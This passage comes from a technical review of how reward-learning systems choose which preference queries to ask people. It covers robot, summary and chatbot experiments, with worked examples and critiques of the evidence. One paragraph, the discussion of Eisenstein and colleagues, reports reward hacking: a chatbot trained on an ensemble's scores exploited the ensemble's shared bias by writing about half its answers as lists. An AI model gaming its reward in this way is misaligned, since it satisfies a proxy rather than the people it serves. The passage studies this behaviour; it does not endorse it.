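where t is the training step. The weight β₀ was 0.05, and the decay rate ρ was between 0.00001 and 0.001. With ρ = 0.0001, the bonus loses half its weight about every 7,000 steps, so the agent gradually turns from exploring to earning the predicted reward.

With a weight of 0.05, the bonus in the delivery example would be 0.03 for the highway, 0.06 for the back road and 0.72 for the cliff road. The robot would try the back road, which is also the most valuable route to ask about. The cliff road's predicted reward plus bonus would still be about −24.3, and the robot would choose it only if the weight exceeded 2.6. Because the bonus is added to the predicted reward, a small weight directs the agent towards uncertain behaviour that might be good, whereas a pure disagreement score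 can also favour behaviour that is predicted to be bad. *UBP2* (2026) applies a similar idea to queries, ranking pairs from all the recordings by a combination of predicted preference and reward uncertainty.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on robot-arm tasks with a simulated labeller and five runs per setting. With 500 answers, it raised the success rate from 86% to 99% at closing a window and from 80% to 100% at closing a door. It did better than the same system without the bonus in 12 of 14 combinations of task and budget, and tied in the other two.

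Some of the individual gains are weak evidence. The 80% success rate for closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as it would if four runs always succeeded and one always failed. The improvement to 100% may therefore be due to a single run. The consistency of the gains across settings is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

RUNE also learned faster than three exploration bonuses that rewarded novelty and ignored the reward model, though those bonuses still improved on PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues found that coverage sampling was no better than uniform sampling, so novelty may be more useful for gathering behaviour than for choosing among existing clips.

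Outside a simulator, sending an agent to uncertain states could be dangerous.

A later comparison makes both remedies look less reliable. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on six robot-arm tasks with a simulated labeller and five runs each. After a million steps, the average success rate was 60% for RUNE and 53% for both QPA and PEBBLE, but results varied widely between tasks. Compared with PEBBLE, QPA raised success from 42% to 80% at pressing a handle but lowered it from 60% to 26% at closing a window. RUNE raised success from 20% to 60% at opening a window but lowered it from 82% to 54% at locking a door.

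Ni and colleagues suggest that uncertain clips can also be poor questions because they may show a robot that hardly moves. Their method selects pairs in which the arm clearly moves, and in different directions, so that people can compare them easily. This selection method and a new exploration bonus together raised PEBBLE's average to 86%. The labeller was simulated, and every pair was equally easy for it to compare, so the experiment could not measure the benefit to people.

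### Learning only what the purpose requires

IDRL is designed for one purpose, finding a good policy in a known environment. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify the purpose. The designer supplies an alignment function f(R, R′) that is high when two reward functions are similar in the ways that matter. The system then scores each query by

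the sum, over possible answers, of P(answer) × the average of f(R, R′) after that answer

where R and R′ are drawn at random from the reward functions that would still be plausible. A good question therefore leaves behind reward functions that are nearly equivalent for the purpose, even if their parameters are very different. Once all the plausible functions are equivalent, more questions have no value.

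The calculation is practical because the system draws one set of reward functions before choosing the query and reuses it for every possible answer, instead of refitting the reward model each time. For each answer, it weights every pair of functions by the probability that both functions give it.

Ellis and colleagues tried three alignment functions:

- The log-likelihood function measures how well each reward function predicts the answers that the other would give to a chosen set of comparisons.
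- EPIC distance ignores differences between reward functions that cannot change the optimal policy.
- The ρ-projection compares how strongly the two functions favour each trajectory on a chosen list.

Ordinary information gain is a special case, in which the purpose is to pin down every parameter of the reward.

The comparisons and trajectories used in f can come from the environment where the agent will work, even if the labeller judges only behaviour from training. This partly solves the problem of deployment hazards, but the designer has to think of the hazards in advance. For example, questions about the cliff road would become more valuable if the delivery robot's designer included days with landslides.

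The experiments tested this kind of transfer with a simulated person, whose answers agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. In an artificial task, the reward depended on 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the target environment. In another task, a robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and the learned reward then had to work for a different model of arm. In a text task, the researchers learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, then tested it on a philosophy forum. The true rewards in that task were random combinations of features such as readability and sentiment.

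The new scores beat ordinary information gain in all three settings, over 50 to 100 runs each. But Ellis and colleagues evaluated the learned rewards with the same kinds of measures that the method optimises, and did not train agents on them. The results are good evidence that a system can target a chosen measure of similarity, but not that agents trained on the learned rewards would behave better. The method relies on sampling many plausible reward functions, and its extension to large neural networks remains future work.

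### Choosing from a fixed set of recordings

If the agent cannot act while it is learning, there is no recent behaviour for QPA to select and no way for RUNE to gather more. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, adapt the idea behind IDRL to this situation. Their system trains several reward models and then trains a value function on each one. A value function estimates the total future reward that an agent can obtain, so it takes into account what the agent would do next. The system asks about the two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximise

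| (Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂)) |

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are two of the value functions.

Suppose one value function gives trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ values of 10 and 6, and another gives them 7 and 9. Under the first, τ₁ is better by 4, and under the second it is worse by 2, so the score is 6. If the second function had instead given 5 and 1, τ₁ would be better by 4 under both, and the score would be zero even though the functions disagree by 5 about the value of each trajectory. Ignoring this shared disagreement suits pairwise questions, which reveal only differences in value.

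The theoretical version of the method compares only policies that might be optimal. The practical formula instead searches all the recorded trajectories. It could still choose the cliff road if the robot had no way to turn back, because the value functions would then disagree about that road as widely as the reward models do.

OPRIDE also uses uncertainty when it trains the final agent. Where the value functions disagree most, it lowers the discount factor, so rewards predicted for the distant future count less. This makes the agent less likely to pursue a high reward that exists only because of an error in the reward model.

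Yang and colleagues allowed ten queries per task, presumably answered using the tasks' true rewards. Over ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, compared with 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for the disagreement-based method from the earlier benchmark of offline reward learning. In six maze tasks, the scores were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1. Both policy-directed methods did much better than disagreement, which supports the original objection, though the methods differ in more than how they choose questions.

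An ablation isolates the effect of the selection rule by using the adjusted discount factor with every rule. Over seven robot-arm tasks, the average score was 58.1 with random queries, 56.8 with disagreement and 83.5 with OPRIDE's rule. Much of OPRIDE's advantage came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. In the sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 78.5, random queries 28.7 and disagreement 18.2. An agent trained on a reward of zero everywhere scored 29.0, so ten answers to queries chosen by disagreement gave a worse result than no answers.

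Such a small budget is a hard test for disagreement sampling, which seems to need a reasonably well-trained ensemble to start from, judging by the earlier running-robot data. Yang and colleagues also tried larger budgets of up to about 20 queries, but the baselines still did not improve significantly on some of the hard tasks.

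## Reward models for text summaries: when disagreement fails to track error

Choosing queries by disagreement works only if the reward models disagree most where their predictions are worst. Researchers experimenting with games and robots mostly assumed that they do. Gleave and Irving tested this assumption for reward models that judge text summaries, after finding that queries chosen by disagreement were no better than queries chosen at random. They knew of no earlier attempt to actively select human feedback when fine-tuning a language model.

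### Four ways to choose 4,096 answers

Gleave and Irving used a pool of 92,858 comparisons from an earlier project, in which human labellers had compared pairs of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Each selection method had access to the summaries but could reveal only 4,096 of the labellers' answers. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the one with the highest score.

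The reward models all began as copies of one language model with 417 million parameters, trained to predict web text. In each copy, Gleave and Irving replaced the final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward. They then trained each whole network on a different random half of the revealed answers, giving those answers double weight.

They compared four methods:

- Random selection took any comparison.
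- Least-confident selection took the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 0.5, as in Lewis and Gale's uncertainty sampling.
- Maximum-variance selection took the comparison on which the members' predicted preferences varied most, as Christiano and colleagues had done for games and robots.
- Thompson sampling drew one member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

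No method predicted people's choices significantly better than random selection. This held over five runs, with both 1,024 and 4,096 answers, and for summaries of both news articles and Reddit posts.

The experiment could have missed a small gain. Even with all 92,858 answers, the 417-million-parameter model predicted people's choices correctly only 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus three points, so an improvement of one or two points would be hard to detect. The experiment also measured only the reward model's accuracy. Thompson sampling favours summaries that might be very good, which would matter most when training a summariser, and Gleave and Irving did not train one.

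### Why good calibration did not help

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the summary won about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not guarantee that a model can find questions worth asking, because it does not separate uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to noise in the answers.

Suppose the ensemble predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer the first summary in each of 200 pairs. In half of these pairs, opinion is divided 70 to 30. In the other half, people are unanimous about every pair, preferring the first summary in 70 pairs and the second in 30, but the ensemble can't distinguish the 70 from the 30. People prefer the first summary 70% of the time in both halves, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated in both. More labels can't improve the predictions for the divided pairs, which already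 match the true split. For the unanimous pairs, the average KL divergence of the truth from the prediction is 0.61 nats, and more labels could remove it. The system therefore has to distinguish divided pairs from unanimous ones to choose well which pairs to show people.

Least-confident selection ranks pairs by total uncertainty, so it can't separate epistemic uncertainty from noise in people's judgements. This would do little harm if every pair were equally noisy, but Gleave and Irving found that noise varied a great deal between pairs of summaries and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty. Least-confident selection would therefore tend to choose pairs that divide people evenly.

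Maximum-variance selection skips noisy pairs if the reward models agree about them, so noise alone can't explain why it also failed. Gleave and Irving considered three further explanations: the ensemble's disagreement might be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, variance might be the wrong way to turn disagreement into a score, or all the comparisons might be about equally informative.

### How closely disagreement tracked error

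Testing the first explanation requires knowing the true probability of each answer, and a handful of human judgements per pair is not enough to determine it. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They labelled part of the data by sampling answers from this "oracle" model's probabilities, then trained new ensembles on those labels. This let them measure each ensemble's error on a pair, without label noise, as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

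The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions was 0.25 with 3 members and at best 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the pairs exactly by error, and 0 that it was no guide to their order. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variance in error rank. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), an ensemble that predicts physical motion instead of rewards reached 0.56 one step ahead, but only about 0.2 after 11 to 15 steps.

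If error and disagreement follow roughly a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 means that of two random pairs, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time. Picking the best of 16 candidates by disagreement would achieve a little over a third of what a perfect ranking could. Disagreement was therefore a weak guide, though one would still expect it to beat random selection slightly. Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty estimates largely caused the failure. They thought variance was unlikely to be the wrong score, since Christiano and colleagues had used it with some success.

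They also give two caveats. Judging summaries is a narrow task compared with open-ended conversation, so random selection may already have covered it well. The system could also choose only among existing pairs, and new pairs written for the purpose might have been more informative. They suggest estimating the best possible result by repeatedly picking whichever comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data, though this wouldn't be a practical method because it requires knowing the answers.

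### Ensembles that are too alike

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Earlier successes with ensembles had mostly involved networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning needs far fewer labels because the network stays close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the members close to one another, which may make their disagreement uninformative. Adding members helped, and they guessed from the trend that thousands might be enough, but they thought it might be necessary to pretrain several language models.

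In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times per task, mostly on human comparisons.

The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but they disagreed when used to pick the best of many responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored each other's choices too highly, while those from other runs scored them significantly lower. More than half the time, two reward models from different runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best. This is good evidence that fine-tuning from a single model hides much of the uncertainty.

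Ensembles with different pretraining also chose better summaries, as judged by a larger reward model. With the largest models, their choices beat ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

However, even these ensembles had errors in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful according to one of them, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. The ensemble's members all scored lists highly, so a disagreement score would have been unlikely to select these answers for a person to check. A reward-maximising query would have been more likely to find them. Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward hacking and did not compare ways of choosing queries, so their experiment doesn't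 show how many labels different pretraining would save.

Other uncertainty estimators take less compute than an ensemble that requires pretraining several language models, but none is clearly better. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with a Bayesian final layer and with dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching parts of it off. None of the four was consistently best at giving high confidence to correct predictions and low confidence to wrong ones. The language model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model, but that training had used about 26 million comparisons, so this is little help to somebody who is short of labels. *RewardUQ* did not use any of the estimators to choose queries. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward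 Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), ensembles and dropout usually picked out reliable predictions better than chance, but not consistently across data sets.

### Adding novelty to disagreement

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system that selects by disagreement can also ask redundant questions. Retraining a reward model after every answer would take too long, so the paper's system chose 320 comparisons at a time. The disagreement scores don't change while the system fills a batch. If the ensemble is uncertain about one pair of summaries of a post, it is often uncertain about other pairs for that post too, and the system selects them all before the first answer can reduce the uncertainty.

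Melo and colleagues used the same human comparisons as Gleave and Irving, a pool of some 92,000 pairs covering about 14,000 different posts. Selecting by mutual information alone put some posts in the first batch more than ten times, and only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

score = U(x, y₁, y₂) + β H(posts already chosen, plus x)

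Here x is a post and y₁ and y₂ are two summaries of it. U measures uncertainty using the mutual information of Houlsby and colleagues, computed with an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model. H favours novelty without using any preference labels. It estimates the entropy of the chosen posts, which is high when they are spread widely over the language model's internal representation of text. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms, and Melo and colleagues used 0.01.

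To compare candidates, the system needs only the part of H that depends on x:

log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th nearest neighbour in the whole collection, so it is large for unusual posts. The count n(x) covers the comparisons already chosen whose posts are at least as close to x as that neighbour. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and d is a constant set to 1. With these settings, the first choice near x lowers the score of x by 0.01, the second by a further 0.005 and the third by a further 0.0033. These reductions are small compared with mutual information, which can reach 0.69 nats, but they can change the order of candidates with similar disagreement. The system can update n(x) after every choice without retraining, so the penalty takes effect within the batch.

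With this term, almost every batch contained no repeated posts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on new Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries, averaged over five runs. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the full set. Selecting by mutual information alone did no better than random selection on Reddit, replicating the earlier null result, but it did help on news.

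Further tests support parts of both diagnoses:

- Removing either term made the results worse, so the gain did not come from novelty alone.
- Replacing mutual information with total uncertainty made them much worse, as one would expect if noisy answers mislead least-confident selection.
- With fixed language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31% to 33%, and mutual information alone still saved nothing, so a bigger model did not cure the problem.

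Melo and colleagues also tried selecting a combination of pairs with extremely high and extremely low predicted rewards. This method had mixed results by itself, and adding the novelty term improved it.

Novelty may have helped here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' robot experiments, because the summary dataset contained many comparisons for each post. The reduction in labels could be smaller in a dataset with one comparison per post. Redundancy is a less likely explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, because they picked each query from 16 random candidates instead of from the whole pool. But BAL-PM shows that an imperfect measure of uncertainty can reduce the number of human labels needed once the system stops requesting labels for near-duplicates.

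The saving leaves out 33,083 other human comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to tune settings such as β, which is more than the 24,000 that BAL-PM selected. Random selection also used these comparisons to decide when to stop, so the comparison between the two methods is fair in that respect, but a new project would not start with such a set. Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted preferences but did not use them to train a summariser. Their only evidence that better predictions give a better final model is a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are single numbers. The novelty term could also favour nonsensical prompts if the language model represents them as unlike everything else.

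Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, pursue both aims with one score, Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down the weights in the reward model's final layer. For a pair with predicted preference p, the score grows with p(1 − p) and with the difference between the two responses' internal representations. Two nearly identical responses score close to zero even though p is 0.5. A very one-sided pair also scores low, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.05 at p = 0.95. The best queries are therefore pairs of clearly different responses with moderate differences in reward. Shen and colleagues report that selecting pairs by this score beat other methods across several language models and data sets, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that a different active method had little or no advantage over random selection in DPO training.

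### Small networks trained from scratch

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of estimating uncertainty, each with both active and random query selection. This separates the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of a better reward model. The 12 tasks were in simulated control, not language, and involved walking and running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. The reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units. A simulated labeller answered queries about 50-step clips, 8 initially and then 60 more, and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

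The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, relies on neural networks having many more weights than they need. It first trains a network on the initial answers and uses the recorded weight changes to find 200 directions in which to keep adjusting it. It then keeps a normal distribution over positions along those directions and updates the distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Sampling from this distribution gives as many plausible reward models as the acquisition function needs, without training each one separately.

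The table shows how much active selection by mutual information improved each method. The measure is the log-likelihood of the correct answers to new comparisons, averaged over the course of learning, in 12 runs per task.

| Method | Source of the varied predictions | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
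| Last-layer sampling | Many plausible final layers | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | A distribution over 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | Parts of one network switched off at random | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained most. Its five networks started from different random weights rather than from one pretrained model, so the result fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion. The support is weak, though, because the tasks, network size and labeller also differed.

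The ensemble gained a lot from active selection but still scored 0.05 below PreferenceEKF with active selection. Active selection contributed only 0.01 of PreferenceEKF's score, so PreferenceEKF with random queries was still about 0.04 ahead of the active ensemble. In these tasks, a better way of learning from the answers improved scores more than a better choice of questions.

The acquisition function also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik selected queries by variance or total entropy instead of mutual information, the two best methods overall, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, did no better than with random queries.

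Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with answers from human crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a model of a single labeller cannot represent. They are also unsure whether their approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

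Finally, they trained agents on the reward models learned from simulated answers. The agents performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models predicted preferences much better than others.

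## Chatbot responses: maximum uncertainty against probable best answers

A reward model that predicts preferences better overall doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. If a chatbot writes many drafts and sends the one its reward model rates highest, the user never sees the poor drafts, so it hardly matters how the model ranks them. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing which two drafts to show a labeller, and judged each by the quality of the answers the chatbot sent.

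### A hundred drafts for every prompt

The system works in batches of 32 prompts. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano writes 100 responses. A selection rule picks two of them, a simulated labeller chooses the better one, and the system updates its reward model before the next batch. The reward model trains on only the latest 3,200 answers.

As the labeller, Dwaracherla and colleagues used another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It converted its scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and picked the preferred response at random according to those probabilities. When the same comparison was repeated, the two labels matched only about 62% of the time, which the researchers liken to questioning a pool of people with different tastes.

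Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the trained reward model selected the highest-scoring one for each prompt. This procedure, called best-of-N, improves the chatbot's answers without changing the language model. The win rate, which measures performance, is the average probability that the labeller would prefer the selected response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

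### Reward heads that stay different

Two of the selection rules need an uncertainty estimate, which came from an epistemic neural network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a network with an extra input, the epistemic index. If the prediction varies with the index, the variation reflects uncertainty that more data could remove.

One example is a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. If a network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, people may be divided or the network may lack data. Predicting two people's answers together distinguishes these cases. If people are evenly divided, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. If everyone would give the same answer but the data don't show which, "both rabbit" and "both duck" each have a probability of 0.5. An epistemic network can express this lack of data by predicting "rabbit"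 for half the values of the index and "duck" for the other half.

In the chatbot experiment, the index is a number from 1 to 10 that selects one of ten reward heads. A head is a small network that converts the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a reward. All ten heads share one frozen copy of Gemini Nano, so the ensemble needs little extra computing. Training minimises

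(average prediction error of the heads) + λ × (distance of their weights from the random starting values)

The usual penalty pulls all weights towards zero, which would make the heads more alike. Here, each head's weights stay close to their own starting values unless the labels move them, so the heads' predictions still differ where there is little data. Using more than ten heads brought little further improvement.

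These heads have even more in common than the members of Gleave and Irving's ensemble, each of which could adjust a whole language model. But in a test like the one with the drawing, they predicted combinations of answers much better than a single reward model did, although the two predicted individual answers about equally well.

### The four rules

- Passive sampling takes two different responses at random from the language model. This is the random baseline.
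- Boltzmann exploration is a reward-maximising rule that uses a single reward model. It draws two responses, giving each a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). A high temperature τ makes the choice almost random, and a low one makes it favour the highest predicted rewards. Low temperatures worked best.
- Infomax calculates, for every pair, the probability that each head gives to the first response winning. It picks the pair for which these probabilities have the highest variance.
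- Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the response that this head rates highest. It then draws again until a head favours a different response. After 30 failed attempts, it takes the second response at random.

Suppose that the language model has written five responses and that the ensemble has four heads, which assign these invented rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean |
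|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1 | −5 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| E | −5 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −3 |

Passive sampling could pick any pair. Boltzmann exploration, using the mean rewards and a temperature of 0.1, picks A and B 98% of the time. Infomax picks D and E, because two heads give D a 0.98 probability of beating E and the other two give it 0.02. Double Thompson sampling picks A and C, because heads 1 and 2 rate C highest and heads 3 and 4 rate A highest.

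The chatbot would currently send A. All four heads make the same prediction about A and B, so an answer to Boltzmann's question wouldn't help to choose between the heads. An answer about D and E would strongly favour either heads 1 and 3 or heads 2 and 4, but each pair includes one head that scores C highly and one that doesn't, so C's average would stay at 1.5 and the chatbot would still send A. But if the labeller preferred C to A, heads 1 and 2 would gain weight, C's average would rise to 2.05, and the chatbot would send C.

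### About a tenth of the labels

In experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling achieved the highest win rates over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the win rate that passive sampling achieved with 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best rule they tried that used a single reward model. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind.

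They explain that Infomax chooses queries for the information they provide, whether or not that information helps to identify good responses. At first, the reward model is so uncertain that almost any answer is useful. Later, Infomax can keep refining its estimates of responses that earlier answers have already shown to be poor, as with D and E, while double Thompson sampling chooses queries about responses that might be the best. The same objection to irrelevant uncertainty motivated Information Directed Reward Learning.

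The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how many of Infomax's queries concerned poor responses. The limit of 3,200 stored answers may also have contributed. After 40,000 queries, the system had discarded 92% of its answers, so an Infomax reward model was training only on recent pairs, chosen because its uncertainty about them was highest. It may have lost some of what it had learned about the best responses. Poor tuning is a less likely cause, because the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each rule.

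They also describe a prompt for which the labeller preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. With double Thompson sampling, the reward model sometimes scored the wrong response higher, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and it ranked the two correctly by 40,000 queries. With Boltzmann exploration, the reward model still ranked them incorrectly. One near-tie is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a system without an estimate of uncertainty can fail to recheck a mistake.

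The best-of-N test suits double Thompson sampling because, to pick one response out of 100, the reward model only has to be right about the top few. Confusing the 60th with the 70th doesn't change which response it picks.

### When the answers also train the language model

Best-of-N can't produce an answer better than the best draft. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduced this arrangement in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* and found that it stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Their own system, SEA, trains the language model on the labelled pairs as they arrive, using DPO or a similar method.

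They also point out that the best query depends on who compares the responses. A public chatbot that asks its users to compare two responses should make both good, because the users came for help. A company that pays labellers can show them bad responses if this leads to a better final model.

One study compared three rules for choosing responses, with a reward model as the labeller. Double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during training, and a pure uncertainty rule similar to Infomax showed the worst, but the uncertainty rule improved the final model faster. A hybrid rule was the most efficient. It chooses the first response by Thompson sampling, then adds the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses an adjustable weight to balance showing probable best responses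 against choosing uncertain comparisons.

Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling lost because its two responses tend to be similarly good. DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response, so it learns less when the two are similarly good. In the earlier experiment, the answers trained only the reward model, and this disadvantage did not arise. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) introduce two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

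### Infomax with a changing language model

Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 comparison later used Infomax again, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), to train Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the current version of Gemma writes 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 heads is used to pick the pair with the most uncertain preference. After every 64 labelled pairs, the system updates both the reward model and the language model. The labeller was again simulated, this time by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

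This system used fewer than 20,000 answers to match a conventional one that had used 200,000. The conventional system collected all its comparisons from the original language model before any training, so the tenfold gain comes partly from updating the language model continuously. Earlier methods that did this tended to collapse after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

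A fairer test of query selection compares infomax with the same continuous system when the two responses in each query are chosen at random from the 16. Infomax did better here too. It used larger heads than the other systems, but larger heads did not help those systems.

One of their examples suggests how random selection can waste a person's answers. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the least uncertain preference was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between those would reveal at most a preference about wording. The pair that Infomax picked was "positive" and "Neutral."

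They did not test double Thompson sampling, so the result doesn't overturn the 2024 ranking. Infomax may also have had an easier task because its candidates came from a language model that kept improving, which probably left fewer poor responses for it to select. Hu and colleagues made a similar argument for asking labellers only about robots' recent behaviour.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million answers would be as useful as a billion in the conventional system. This is speculative because it extrapolates the conventional system's curve to 5,000 times as many answers as the experiment used.

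### Choosing prompts instead of responses

Most of these systems ask the labeller about every prompt, even if the reward model already knows which response is best. SEA has its reward heads label a set proportion of the pairs instead. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which prompts need a labeller at all:

1. The language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
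2. An ensemble of 20 reward heads votes on each prompt, with each head choosing the response it rates highest. If pⱼ is the share of votes for response j, the prompt's vote entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.
3. An automatic threshold divides the batch into prompts with high and low vote entropy.
4. For the high-entropy prompts, the system selects a pair much as the SEA hybrid does and asks the labeller.
5. For the others, it selects the pair about which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and accepts that prediction as the label.
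6. The language model trains on both kinds of label using DPO. The reward heads train only on the labeller's answers, so they don't learn from their own mistakes.

Vote entropy is crude for a single pair, but it has an advantage here because the heads vote only on which response is best. In the five-response example, the votes split evenly between A and C, for an entropy of 0.69. If the language model hadn't written C, all four heads would vote for A, and the entropy would be zero despite their disagreement about D and E. In practice, the median prompt had an entropy of 0.41, close to that of a 17-to-3 split. At least a tenth of the prompts had unanimous votes.

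The threshold comes from Otsu's method, a technique for separating light and dark areas of an image. It tries every possible split of the scores and chooses the one that maximises

w₀ w₁ (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. For scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the best split is between 0.1 and 0.7. The share of prompts that went to the labeller varied from 19% to 66% between batches. Because the threshold is relative, the system keeps asking even when disagreement is low everywhere.

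AERO also drops pairs that appear too close to call. It averages the entropy of the heads' individual predictions and excludes any pair that scores above 0.6 nats, a threshold that a single prediction exceeds when it is roughly between 0.29 and 0.71. This average is the noise term in the mutual-information score of Houlsby and colleagues. In these experiments, however, the labeller was a reward model that always picked the higher-scoring response, so its answers contained no noise. The filter could therefore remove only near-ties and pairs that the heads had not yet learned to predict, whereas with real labellers it would also remove pairs that get noisy answers.

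AERO can produce questions with obvious answers because it picks the second response to maximise the variance of the difference in reward, rather than of the predicted preference. If it had chosen A first in the example, it would add D or E, even though every head gives A at least a 95% chance of winning. The filter doesn't prevent this because it removes only close pairs.

### Fewer labels, but how many were needed?

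Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, Online DPO and COPO. Online DPO collects feedback on two random responses from the current language model. COPO adds a novelty bonus to DPO training, which encourages the language model to write unfamiliar responses. The researchers had to adapt COPO to their setting.

The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses. The win rates are adjusted for length because language-model judges tend to favour longer responses. The number of labels is in brackets.

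| Language model | Before training | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 12.5 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 38.9 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored at least as well. Its lead in quality is convincing only for Qwen. For the smaller Llama model, AERO's lead over SEA and COPO is within the variation between three runs, and the larger Llama model had only one run per system. On Arena-Hard, another test of the larger model, AERO scored 17.2, Online DPO 17.7 and the untrained model 17.0, which is too close to rank them.

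AERO needs fewer labels but more computing time. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, it took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with about 67 for Online DPO, mainly because AERO generates ten times as many responses. AERO's heads are also built on a network that other researchers had already trained to rank responses, and the label counts don't include that training.

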